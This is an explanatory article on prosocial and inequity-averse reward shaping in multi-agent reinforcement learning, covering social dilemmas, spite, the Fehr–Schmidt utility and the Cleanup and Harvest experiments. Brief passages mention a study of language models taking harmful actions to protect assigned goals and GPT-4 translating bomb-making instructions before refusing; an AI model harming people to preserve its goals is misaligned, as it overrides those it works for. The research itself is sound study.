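# Prosocial and inequity-averse reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning

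## Social dilemmas, learning agents and added rewards

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent learns whatever behavior earns it the most reward, and when interests conflict, that often includes depleting a common resource or attacking rivals. Prosocial and inequity-averse reward shaping methods address this by changing the reward rather than the environment. The designer adds to an agent's reward a term that rises when other agents do well, or one that falls when payoffs are unequal. Behavioral economists introduced such terms to explain why people in experiments give away money they could keep.

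### One learner, then several

In the simplest case, a single agent observes the state of its environment at each step, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) writes the goal as the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took a little toward the reward it received plus the discounted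 value of the best next action.

A Markov game extends this to several agents. It has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a separate reward function. A transition function gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. An agent's reward therefore depends on its co-players, meaning all the other agents in the game. In most experiments with mixed interests, each agent sees only part of the state, such as the squares in front of it.

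Q-learning provably converges on the best policy for a single agent in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions. This guarantee is lost when several agents learn together, because each agent's improvements change the environment the others are adapting to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the same learning rule can then cycle without ever converging. This also matters for studying harmful behavior, because an agent's policy is a response to the co-players it trained with, and different co-players may lead to different behavior.

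### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the weight on others

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives payoffs of 3 each for two cooperators and 1 each for two defectors. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. The literature calls the two reasons to defect greed (4 beats 3 against a cooperator) and fear (1 beats 0 against a defector). Defection is the better choice whatever the co-player does, so two self-interested agents get 1 each when they could have had 3.

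Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) observe that all of these payoffs follow from two rules: a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other 3. A player who defects instead of cooperating therefore gains 1 and deprives the other of 3.

These payoffs are extrinsic reward, the payoff that the environment itself gives. Reward shaping adds an intrinsic reward, a term of the designer's choosing, and the agent learns from the total. The simplest social term is a fixed fraction of the co-player's payoff:

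$$u_i = r_i + w\,r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own extrinsic reward, $r_j$ is the co-player's, and $w$ is the weight on the co-player's reward in the agent's total, $u_i$. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) traces the form to the economist John Ledyard, who used it in 1995 to model human subjects. A weight of zero describes a selfish player, a positive weight an altruistic one and a negative weight a spiteful one. The table gives $u_i$ for three weights.

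| Own move / co-player's move | Payoffs (own, co-player's) | $w = -1/2$ | $w = 0$ | $w = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Defect / cooperate | 4, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0, 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Defect / defect | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating yields $3 + 3w$ and defecting yields 4, so cooperating is better when $w$ exceeds 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating yields $4w$ and defecting yields $1 + w$, which gives the same threshold. In both cases, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 3, so it is worthwhile exactly when $3w > 1$. Cooperation is dominant above that weight, and the dilemma disappears. At lower weights the prosocial term does not change the agent's choice, so an agent with $w = 0.2$ still defects, as it would with $w = 0$.

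Willis and colleagues derive the same threshold using contracts in which each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and gives the rest to the other player. This is equivalent to a weight of $w = (1-s)/s$ on the other player's reward. Cooperation becomes dominant once each agent keeps less than three quarters. In a three-player version, where a cooperator's gift of 3 is split evenly between two co-players, the threshold share falls to three fifths because each agent must now place the same weight of 1/3 on two co-players instead of one.

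A contract moves existing reward between agents, whereas an intrinsic term adds new reward. Willis and colleagues object that a self-interested agent would have no reason to adopt such a term. This is a good objection when agents have different owners, but it matters less when one developer trains the whole population and can set its rewards.

An agent's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma show only whether its weight $w$ is above or below 1/3. Agents with weights of 0.2, 0 and −0.5 all defect, so an observer cannot tell the selfish agent (0) from the spiteful one (−0.5). A further option can reveal a negative weight. If the agent can give up 1 point of its own payoff to remove 3 from the co-player's, doing so changes its total by $-1 - 3w$. This is a loss when $w$ is zero or above and a gain when $w$ is below −1/3. At −1/2, the gain is 0.5. At $w = -1$, the total is the difference between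 the two scores, so the agent values mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally, at zero.

People sometimes give up money to harm others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Someone who turns down 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to deprive the proposer of 8, which any weight below −1/4 on the proposer's payoff would explain. A dislike of having less than others would also explain it, and Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt took this approach in their 1999 model of inequity aversion. Spite also doesn't fit the observed offers well. Capraro and colleagues report that if rejections came from fixed negative weights, proposers should offer substantially more than they do.

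### By-product, means and end

An agent that lowers a co-player's payoff may be doing one of three quite different things.

In a social dilemma, an agent may harm others only as a by-product of pursuing its own reward. Willis and colleagues describe villagers who log a shared forest faster than it regrows. Each extra tree a villager cuts leaves the others worse off, but the villager gains nothing from their loss and would be just as content if the others had a second forest.

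Agents can also learn to harm others as a means to more reward. A clear example is Gathering, a grid-world game by Leibo and colleagues in which two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the target from the game for a set time. A hit gives neither agent any reward. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and removals were long, and less where apples were plentiful. When apples were very abundant, even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to attack, because the apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them. Larger neural networks attacked more than small ones, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to hitting a moving rival being harder to learn than picking apples.

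Researchers now build the same structure into tests of language models. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) pairs goals with harms so that a model can preserve its goal only by doing the harm. Each conflict appears in several forms, from a few lines of text to a simulated inbox.

Lastly, the harm may be the point. That is spite.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test that distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he had been certain to get it anyway. The loss of the car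 was a side effect, since he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed regardless. By this test, the villagers do not intend their neighbors' loss, but the Gathering agents do intend to remove their rivals.

The test does not distinguish harm used as a means from harm done out of spite, since in both cases the agent acts in order to cause the harm. Separating them requires changing how much the agent gains from the harm. Suppose an attack in Gathering lets the attacker collect $g$ extra apples, but the attacker misses $c$ apples while aiming and the rival loses $\ell$. If the attacker places weight $w$ on the rival's reward, its total changes by $g - c - w\ell$. When apples are abundant, $g$ approaches zero, and a selfish agent ($w = 0$) has no reason to fire. An agent with a negative $w$ may still have a reason, possibly a stronger one, because an absent rival misses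 more apples when they are plentiful.

Even this evidence needs care, because an agent can keep following a policy after the conditions in which it learned that policy have changed. Ward and colleagues discuss CoinRun, a video game in which agents trained with the coin always at the far right of the level learned to run right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it ran on to the end of the level. An agent that learned to attack amid scarcity could likewise keep attacking amid plenty out of habit, without any preference about its rival. The term "harm-seeking strategy" therefore refers to a policy that lowers co-players' payoffs, whether as a goal or as a learned habit. A change in behavior can also mislead. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated bomb-making instructions on request but refused once the user claimed to know the recipe already. Applied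 naively, their criterion implies that the model had been trying to teach the user to make explosives.

### What spite is

An agent is spiteful, as Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define the term in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences." This section uses their definition. In biology, spite in W. D. Hamilton's sense is a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) adopts that sense from earlier work. The 2023 definition also covers harm to others that does not hurt the agent itself, provided the agent wants that harm for its own sake.

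They distinguish three kinds of spite. Generalized spite is a preference for frustrating others as such, which corresponds to a negative $w$ toward everyone. Vengeful spite targets those who the agent believes have wronged it or broken a norm, and excludes punishment meant purely to deter future offenses. Group-specific spite targets members of a particular group.

A single constant $w$ cannot represent vengeful or group-specific spite, but richer models from economics and game theory come close. In a 1998 model by David Levine, the weight player $i$ gives player $j$ is $(\alpha_i + \lambda\alpha_j)/(1+\lambda)$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ are the players' levels of altruism and $\lambda$ is how strongly $i$ responds to $j$'s altruism. If $\lambda = 0.5$, a mildly kind player ($\alpha_i = 0.2$) who meets a spiteful one ($\alpha_j = -0.8$) gives them a weight of about −0.13, becoming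 slightly spiteful in return. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) gives each player a separate weight for every co-player, so a player can be altruistic toward one and spiteful toward another.

The conditional kinds are easy to miss in testing. An agent that gives its usual partners a weight of +1/2 will cooperate with them indefinitely, whatever weight it would give strangers or defectors. The conditional kinds may also be more likely in systems that learn from human behavior. Macé and colleagues judge that an unconditional wish to impose large costs on others is rare in people, while a desire to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous.

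They worry about spite mainly because it makes ruinous conflict more likely. A conflict usually destroys resources on both sides, but a spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as partial compensation for its own. It also values victory more because the loser is left with less. In an invented example, two agents can divide 10 units by agreement or fight, and a fight destroys 4 units and gives the remaining 6 to either side with equal odds. A selfish agent expects 3 units from fighting and accepts any share above that, so every division between 3–7 and 7–3 suits both. If each agent instead puts a weight of −1/2 on the other's payoff, each accepts only shares above about 4.33 units, and the range of acceptable divisions shrinks to a third of its former width. Agents who are unsure of each other's limits will then fail to agree more often.

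At a weight of −1 the range closes. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) calls a conflict costly when there is another outcome that all the parties prefer. Two agents with weights of −1 have no such outcome, so by their own preferences the fight isn't costly, even though it destroys four units.

### Motive or occasion

A positive $w$ in the training reward can make harmful behavior disappear without removing the pressure toward it. Suppose a training scheme scores agents partly on beating one another, so that their reward is $r_i - \tfrac{1}{2}r_j$; schemes of this type may select for spite. The designer adds a prosocial term of $+r_j$, which makes the net weight $+\tfrac{1}{2}$, and agents that learn from this reward cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the designer then removes the term and the agents keep learning, the weight returns to $-\tfrac{1}{2}$,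 at which an agent increases its reward by giving up 1 unit of its own payoff to destroy 3 of the other's. A trained agent also retains only a policy, not the reward formula, and that policy may reflect a regard for others or just having learned that attacks were unrewarding in this particular game.

When a scheme makes agents stop harming each other, it may have removed their motive for harm or only the opportunity, and good behavior under training conditions cannot show which. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that works on preventing extreme suffering from advanced AI, counts something as a system's preference only if it guides the system's choices across a wide range of contexts, including ones outside its training. By that standard, a single game cannot show whether an agent is spiteful. The evidence has to come from how agents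 behave when the added reward, the co-players or the rules change. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* still listed as "largely unanswered" whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict, and whether any such effect survives further training or a move to unfamiliar tasks.

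## Inequity-averse agents in the Cleanup and Harvest games

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind ran the founding experiment on inequity-averse learning agents, reported in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They trained agents in groups of five in two grid-world games, Cleanup and Harvest, and subtracted a penalty for unequal payoffs from each agent's reward. Researchers still use both games and treat the 2018 agents as a baseline. The results are more mixed than the title suggests. Penalizing agents for earning more than others solves Cleanup, and penalizing them for earning less solves Harvest, but the Harvest solution wastes much of what the group gains.

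### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

Experimental economists had a puzzle. People take a free ride in voluntary cooperation games when they can, yet cooperation becomes stable once players can punish free riders, even though punishing costs the punisher. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that both patterns follow if some people care about equity. Player $i$ in a group of $N$ has the utility

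$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

where $r_i$ is the player's own payoff, $B_i$ is the average amount by which the player is behind the others, and $A_i$ is the average amount by which the player is ahead of them:

$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(0,\,r_j - r_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(0,\,r_i - r_j)$$

Only players who have more than $i$ add to $B_i$, and only those who have less add to $A_i$. The parameter $\alpha$ therefore measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, or envy, and $\beta$ measures advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt. "Envy" and "guilt" are shorthand for the two penalties, not claims about feelings. Fehr and Schmidt argue that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ in most people, but Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence for that as mixed.

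In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, defecting against a cooperator now yields $4 - 4\beta$ instead of 4, and cooperating still yields 3, so guilt makes cooperation the better reply once $\beta$ exceeds 1/4. Guilt has no effect against a defector, because a player who cooperates ends up 4 points behind, with a utility of $-4\alpha$, while defecting yields 1. A sufficiently large fixed weight on the co-player's payoff makes cooperation the best choice whatever the co-player does, but an inequity-averse player cooperates only when it expects the other to cooperate.

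With two players, the formula puts a weight on the co-player's payoff that is positive when the player is ahead and negative when the player is behind. A player who is ahead has utility $(1-\beta)r_i + \beta r_j$. A player who is behind has utility $(1+\alpha)r_i - \alpha r_j$, so the weight on the co-player's payoff, relative to the weight on the player's own, is $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This explains why someone might refuse 2 out of 10 in the ultimatum game, because accepting yields $2 - 6\alpha$, which is less than the 0 from refusing when $\alpha$ is above 1/3. It also explains why the same person would accept an even split, whereas a fixed spiteful weight would still count against accepting.

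Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. At $\alpha = 5$, a player who is behind puts a weight of −5/6 on the leader's payoff relative to its own, and would give up a point to take 3 from the leader. The envy term is thus very close to spite as Macé and colleagues define it, because it directly rewards an agent for another's loss when the agent is behind, even if the designer added the term to promote fairness.

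### From single payoffs to reward traces

The static utility compares final payoffs, but in a game of many steps the players' rewards arrive at different times. If one agent eats an apple at step 40 and another eats one at step 45, a step-by-step comparison registers two inequalities where there is hardly one. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time. Each player's trace follows the rule

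$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ controls how quickly past rewards fade. The agent then learns from the reward

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i B_i^t - \beta_i A_i^t$$

where $B_i^t$ and $A_i^t$ are the same two averages as before, with traces in place of payoffs. The lead that guilt penalizes is therefore

$$A_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(0,\,e_i^t - e_j^t)$$

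The guilt term in the 2018 paper's formula subtracts player $j$'s trace from itself, evidently an indexing error. The version above follows from the static utility, and Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) give an equivalent formula in *Fairness over Equality*.

A guilt weight as small as 0.05 can matter because the traces make an agent incur the penalty at every step until the gap fades. For example, suppose traces keep 98 percent of their value from one step to the next. An apple that puts an agent one ahead of all four co-players then reduces its reward by 0.05 on the first step, but by about 2.5 in total if nobody eats anything else, which is more than the reward for eating the apple. Weights in the static utility and in the trace version are therefore not comparable, and the strength of the penalty depends on $\lambda$ as much as on $\beta$.

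This method requires every agent to see every other agent's reward trace at each step. The designer of a simulation can supply these values, but agents with separate owners would not have access to them.

### Two games and a fining beam

In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in a field. Waste builds up in a separate body of water, and apples grow more slowly as it accumulates. Above a certain level of waste, no apples grow. Each episode starts just past that level, so somebody has to clean before anyone can eat. Agents get no reward for cleaning and have to leave the field to do it. This makes Cleanup a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must give up reward to provide something that everyone shares.

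Harvest also has apples, but no cleaning. An apple regrows only if other apples remain within a radius of two squares. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.5 percent with one apple in that radius, 2 percent with two, and 5 percent with three or more. A patch that agents strip bare never recovers. This creates what social scientists call a commons dilemma: each agent does best in the short run by eating quickly, but over the 1,000 steps of an episode, the group does best if agents leave some apples in every patch.

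In both games, agents can also fire a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the firing agent's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss subtracts nothing. Unlike the beam in Gathering, the fining beam doesn't remove the target from play, so it leaves no extra apples for the agent that fired it. An agent that cares only about its own apples therefore has reason to fine another only if doing so changes what the target does later.

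The agents learn with asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. Each agent has a neural network with an actor output, which chooses actions, and a critic output, which estimates the return from the current situation. When an action leads to a higher return than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes that action more likely. Twenty-four copies of each agent play in parallel to supply experience. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares, receives no shared group reward, and learns independently of the others.

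Before testing any remedy, Hughes and colleagues checked that the games are social dilemmas. In a matrix game the payoffs show this directly, but here "cooperate" and "defect" are whole policies. They therefore used a Schelling diagram, which plots the reward one player gets from cooperating and from defecting against the number of others who cooperate. A game qualifies if everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect, if a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors who exploit it, and if defecting brings more reward than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. They obtained the two kinds of policy by training agents in modified versions of the games. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. The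 resulting curves met the conditions in both games.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests current frontier models in open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest and finds that none fully resolves either dilemma. One agent in the Cleanup version reasoned, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

### Guilt works in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Plain A3C agents, without any social term, reached poor outcomes in both games.

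In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents came to rely on two members who consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's collective return rose well above the baseline without fines. For this to work, most of the group had to be guilty, because selfish agents could eat the apples and leave the cleaning to others. Envy brought no improvement.

The results in Harvest were nearly the reverse of those in Cleanup. Groups of five guilty agents did only slightly better than the baseline. Groups with envious agents did much better, and one envious agent among five was enough to produce the improvement. That agent fined the others when they overharvested, and they learned to harvest less.

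An envious agent fires because fining a co-player who is ahead can raise its own reward. Suppose one co-player's trace is 10 points above the agent's and the other three are level with it. With $\alpha = 5$, the envy penalty is 12.5 per step. A hit removes this penalty by putting the leader far behind. The shot also takes 1 point from the agent, leaving it 1 point behind each of the other three, which adds an envy penalty of 3.75. Its reward on that step is 7.75 higher than if it had held fire, whereas a selfish agent would have lost a point. The reward penalizes being behind and contains no norm against overharvesting, though the fines look like enforcement of one. In a separate two-player test, envious agents also removed a richer player's apples with no gain to themselves.

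Each hit in this policing lowers the group's total reward by 51 points, the amount gained from eating 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues compare apples eaten with collective return in Harvest and conclude that envy produces cooperation "in a grossly inefficient manner." They note that people in laboratory games also lose much of the gain from cooperation to punishment.

Collective return can also mislead in the other direction. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a Harvest group scores very well when one agent never learns to collect apples, because one fewer agent is depleting the patches. Its results exclude such runs, as did those of Hughes and colleagues. Without this exclusion, a penalty that only kept one agent from learning to collect apples could be mistaken for a method that taught restraint.

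### Why the timing of the penalty matters

Hughes and colleagues attribute both successes mainly to credit assignment, the problem of working out which action led to which result. An agent that strips a patch gets its apples immediately, but the loss arrives hundreds of steps later, mixed with the effects of everything else that has happened. Inequity aversion penalizes defection sooner. A guilty agent loses reward as soon as it pulls ahead, and an envious co-player has a reason to fine it at about the same time.

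Delaying the intrinsic reward tested whether it works as an early warning. The benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest, so the penalty has to arrive promptly. However, a late penalty also attaches to whatever unrelated action the agent is taking by then, so the test cannot fully separate an early warning from ordinary usable feedback.

The appendix gives a short model of the argument. Over a brief horizon the damage from defecting has not yet arrived, so a defector earns $d$ and a cooperator earns a smaller amount $c$, whatever the others do. If $x$ of the $N$ agents cooperate, the average payoff is $d - (d-c)x/N$. Guilt charges a defector for its lead over this average, leaving it with

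$$\tilde D = d - \beta\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}$$

A cooperator still gets $c$, since nobody has less. The appendix swaps the two Greek letters, but here $\beta$ still stands for guilt. Cooperation gives the higher payoff when $\beta x/N$ is greater than 1.

That inequality means the guilt weight must exceed 1, far above the 1/4 that was enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma. There, a defector's gain of 1 opened a gap of 4, because the harm to the other player was immediate. Here the gap is no bigger than the gain. A one-time penalty of 0.05 is too small to offset that gain, but the accumulated penalty can be large enough. At the 2.5 of the earlier illustration, cooperating becomes the better choice once more than 40 percent of the group cooperates. The inequality also means that guilt works only when enough agents already cooperate. In Cleanup, agents' earliest learned behavior includes a good deal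 of cleaning, so the group can begin above the threshold. In Harvest, the earliest behavior is to grab apples, so guilt has little effect.

For envy, the model assumes that fines fall more heavily on defectors than on cooperators. Write the two burdens as $k_D$ and $k_C$, each multiplied by the gap between the average payoff and a cooperator's payoff, $(d-c)(1-x/N)$. Cooperating then pays more when

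$$(k_D - k_C)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right) > 1$$

The pressure is strongest when almost everyone defects, and it weakens as defectors become rare. If $k_D - k_C$ is 5, the group moves toward 80 percent cooperation whether it starts above or below that level. This suits Harvest, where agents defect when learning begins. According to the appendix, the pressure would not develop in Cleanup, because when agents begin by cooperating, none of them has a chance to learn policing.

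The argument depends mostly on its assumption about who gets fined. Hughes and colleagues support this assumption by suggesting that moving away from a policing agent may itself be the cooperative act in Harvest, since the target leaves the patch alone, and that agents that fine others may avoid one another for fear of retaliation. Both reasons are plausible, but the envy term does not distinguish an agent that overharvested from one that found a rich patch and used it carefully, since both have earned more than the envious agent.

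The paper also gives a simpler explanation, based on what agents can discover by trial and error. In Cleanup, the quickest way for a guilty agent to shrink its lead is to clean, because cleaning grows apples for others to eat. A fine may push an agent to try something new, but it does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, an agent's lead depends on the constantly changing supply of apples near it, so guilt is a noisy signal for learning restraint, whereas a fine for overharvesting comes at the right time and place.

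### What later work changes

Hughes and colleagues acknowledged their method's limits. Guilty agents are "quite exploitable." Success depends on the task, and the designer must choose the right mix of guilty, envious and selfish agents for each game. The penalties are also based on past outcomes rather than predictions, which is a weakness when luck plays a large part. Researchers soon found other ways to produce cooperation in Cleanup, including agents that imitate how "nice" their co-players are. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) applies the idea of envy to reputation instead of payoff. Its agents lose reward mainly for having a lower reputation than their peers, and to a lesser degree when their peers free-ride.

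One line of work combines concern for equality with concern for others' gains. Inequity aversion alone gives an agent no reason to prefer a rich equal group to a poor equal one, beyond its own share. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use a standard function from economics:

$$u = \left(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

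The weight $a$ measures selfishness. At $\rho = 1$ the function is a weighted average, and lower values of $\rho$ penalize unequal returns. With $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, returns of 5 and 5 give a value of 5, while 8 and 2 give only 4.5. The inputs are whole returns, including future rewards, so an agent that has just been cleaning gets credit for the apples that follow.

In a hard version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time, both agents in a pair trained with the combined reward became cleaners in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs. Collective reward per step was 0.31, compared with 0.14. In Harvest the figures were 0.72 and 0.43, from a single random seed. Selfish agents reached 0.49, more than the inequity-averse pair. But with only two agents, an envious agent had no wider group to police. The combined reward also tends to produce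 agents that do not punish free riders. This avoids the reward lost to fines, but it is unclear how such agents would fare among selfish ones.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, get a similar combination from logarithms. Each agent maximizes

$$J_i = \log V_i + w\sum_{j\neq i}\log V_j$$

where $V_j$ is the expected return of agent $j$. Going from 10 apples to 20 counts as much as going from 100 to 200, so helping the worst-off agent is usually the cheapest way to raise the total. With seven agents in Cleanup and full weight on others ($w = 1$), groups ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents that maximized the plain sum of returns. In the plain-sum groups only two agents learned to harvest. A second experiment varied the weight and found that partial altruism, with $w = 0.7$, did best and full altruism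 did worst.

The method needs positive returns because a logarithm is undefined at zero and below. It could not handle a fine of 50 without modification. Xu and colleagues also concede that apples regrew too fast in their setup for seven agents to create real scarcity, and that they have not proved that learning converges.

Another open question is how large the social term should be. Hughes and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trying many values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, try to measure the weight in people. They used records from 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes on behalf of a partner as well, and repeatedly rated their happiness. Participants' happiness fell further when the partner lost a gamble the participant had chosen than when the partner had chosen it. They used this difference to calculate a guilt weight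 of 1.118. In a simulated version of the task, they multiplied the weight by the partner's shortfall and subtracted the result from the deciding agent's reward.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices | Total payoff per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.101 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 |
| 1.118 (fitted) | 0.459 | 18.4 |
| People | 0.484 | – |

The fitted weight comes closest to human behavior, but this is weak support for the method. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39 and a p-value of 0.44, so the data cannot distinguish 1.118 from 1 or from zero. The estimate also measures a difference in happiness ratings, but Mehta and Shah apply it to a shortfall in payoff, and they trained each condition only once. The table does show that more guilt reduced the pair's earnings, because the agents gave up profitable gambles. This guilt responds to harm from the agent's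 own risky choice, whereas the 2018 penalty applies to any lead, however the agent gained it.

Demir and colleagues studied unequal opportunities by training ten agents in a version of Harvest where five earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. The low earners fell behind however they played. Under inequity aversion, they stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each agent's reward trace to the range between its own lowest and highest values so far, then comparing the rescaled values. They combined this with stronger penalties for more influential agents and estimates passed between neighbors. The combination kept both types harvesting, with less use of the beam.

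The most thorough retest of the 2018 agents is *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), which examines whether agents need to see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then uses that prediction to estimate others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. For example, an agent that received a reward of 1 for eating an apple assumes that another agent probably receives 1 for doing the same. These estimates replace the true rewards in the traces. An optional look-ahead adds the future return that the agent would expect in the other's position. The table gives mean group totals per episode and the return of the worst-off agent, over eight fresh training runs, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The baseline uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to A3C. The prosocial learner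 adds a multiple of the others' average trace to its own reward.

| Learner | Cleanup: group | Cleanup: worst-off | Harvest: group | Harvest: worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards (2018 design) | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards, look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |

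In Cleanup, the agents that could not see others' rewards did better than those that could, and they shared the work more evenly. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the worse results of the agents that could see rewards to the backward-looking comparison. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. With a strong guilt penalty, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating, so the penalty chosen in tuning was weak. Most of the advantage seems to come from the look-ahead rather than the estimates, since adding it roughly doubled the return of the estimating agents.

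When Mohamed and colleagues cut each agent's view to 15 by 15 squares, the size used in 2018, inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing in Cleanup unless they also had memory. The 2018 design, which lacks the look-ahead, still earned 573 in that setting. The agents with the look-ahead still estimated rewards accurately, but they misjudged the value of a co-player's unfamiliar surroundings and reacted to inequities that did not exist.

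In the Harvest retest, the 2018 design left the group far worse off than agents with no social reward. The group's total averaged −1,935 and varied widely between runs, with a 95 percent interval of ±4,576. Only the beam can push the total below zero, so agents were fining one another on a large scale. The 2018 experiment gave agents the same incentive to bring down whoever was ahead, but there it led to restraint, along with heavy fines, and a single envious agent rescued the group. The retest used another learning algorithm, a different map and seven agents instead of five, and Mohamed and colleagues do not isolate which change was responsible. The agents that relied on estimates avoided the fighting, but tuning had given them a weaker envy penalty, and they harvested little more than selfish ones.

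## When an agent reduces inequality by destroying what others have

In Harvest, a fine from an envious agent lowers the score of a co-player who is ahead, and it benefits the whole group later by discouraging overharvesting. Hughes and colleagues also built a game, Take apples, in which only the first effect is possible. Two agents occupy separate rooms, and the left-hand agent starts with twice as many apples as the right-hand agent. The right-hand agent has a button that removes every apple the other has not yet collected. Pressing it brings the right-hand agent no apples. It cannot work as a deterrent either, because the left-hand agent cannot affect the right-hand room. Selfish agents did not press the button, but envious agents did.

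Philosophers call this leveling down: reducing inequality by lowering the payoff of those who have more, with no gain to anyone else.

In two companion games, the richer agent has the button. In Give apples, pressing it adds apples to the poorer agent's room and takes none from the richer one. In Dictate apples, one agent starts with all the apples and can press the button to send the other whatever it has not yet eaten. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than selfish agents in both games, even though pressing it in Dictate apples can only reduce their own extrinsic reward. Hughes and colleagues present all three games as evidence that inequity-averse agents depart from self-interest as people do. They note that most people in laboratory versions of the dictator game give away between 10 and 50 percent of their money, but they cite no comparable human figure for Take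 apples.

### The price of another agent's loss

The two-player Fehr–Schmidt utility explains the button presses. An agent that is behind has utility $(1+\alpha)r_i - \alpha r_j$. Suppose it can pay $c$ from its own payoff to destroy $d$ of the other's, and the other stays ahead. Its utility then changes by

$$\alpha d - (1+\alpha)c$$

which is a gain whenever

$$\frac{d}{c} > \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}$$

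At $\alpha = 5$, the threshold is 1.2. An agent with this weight will give up 1 point to destroy anything more than 1.2.

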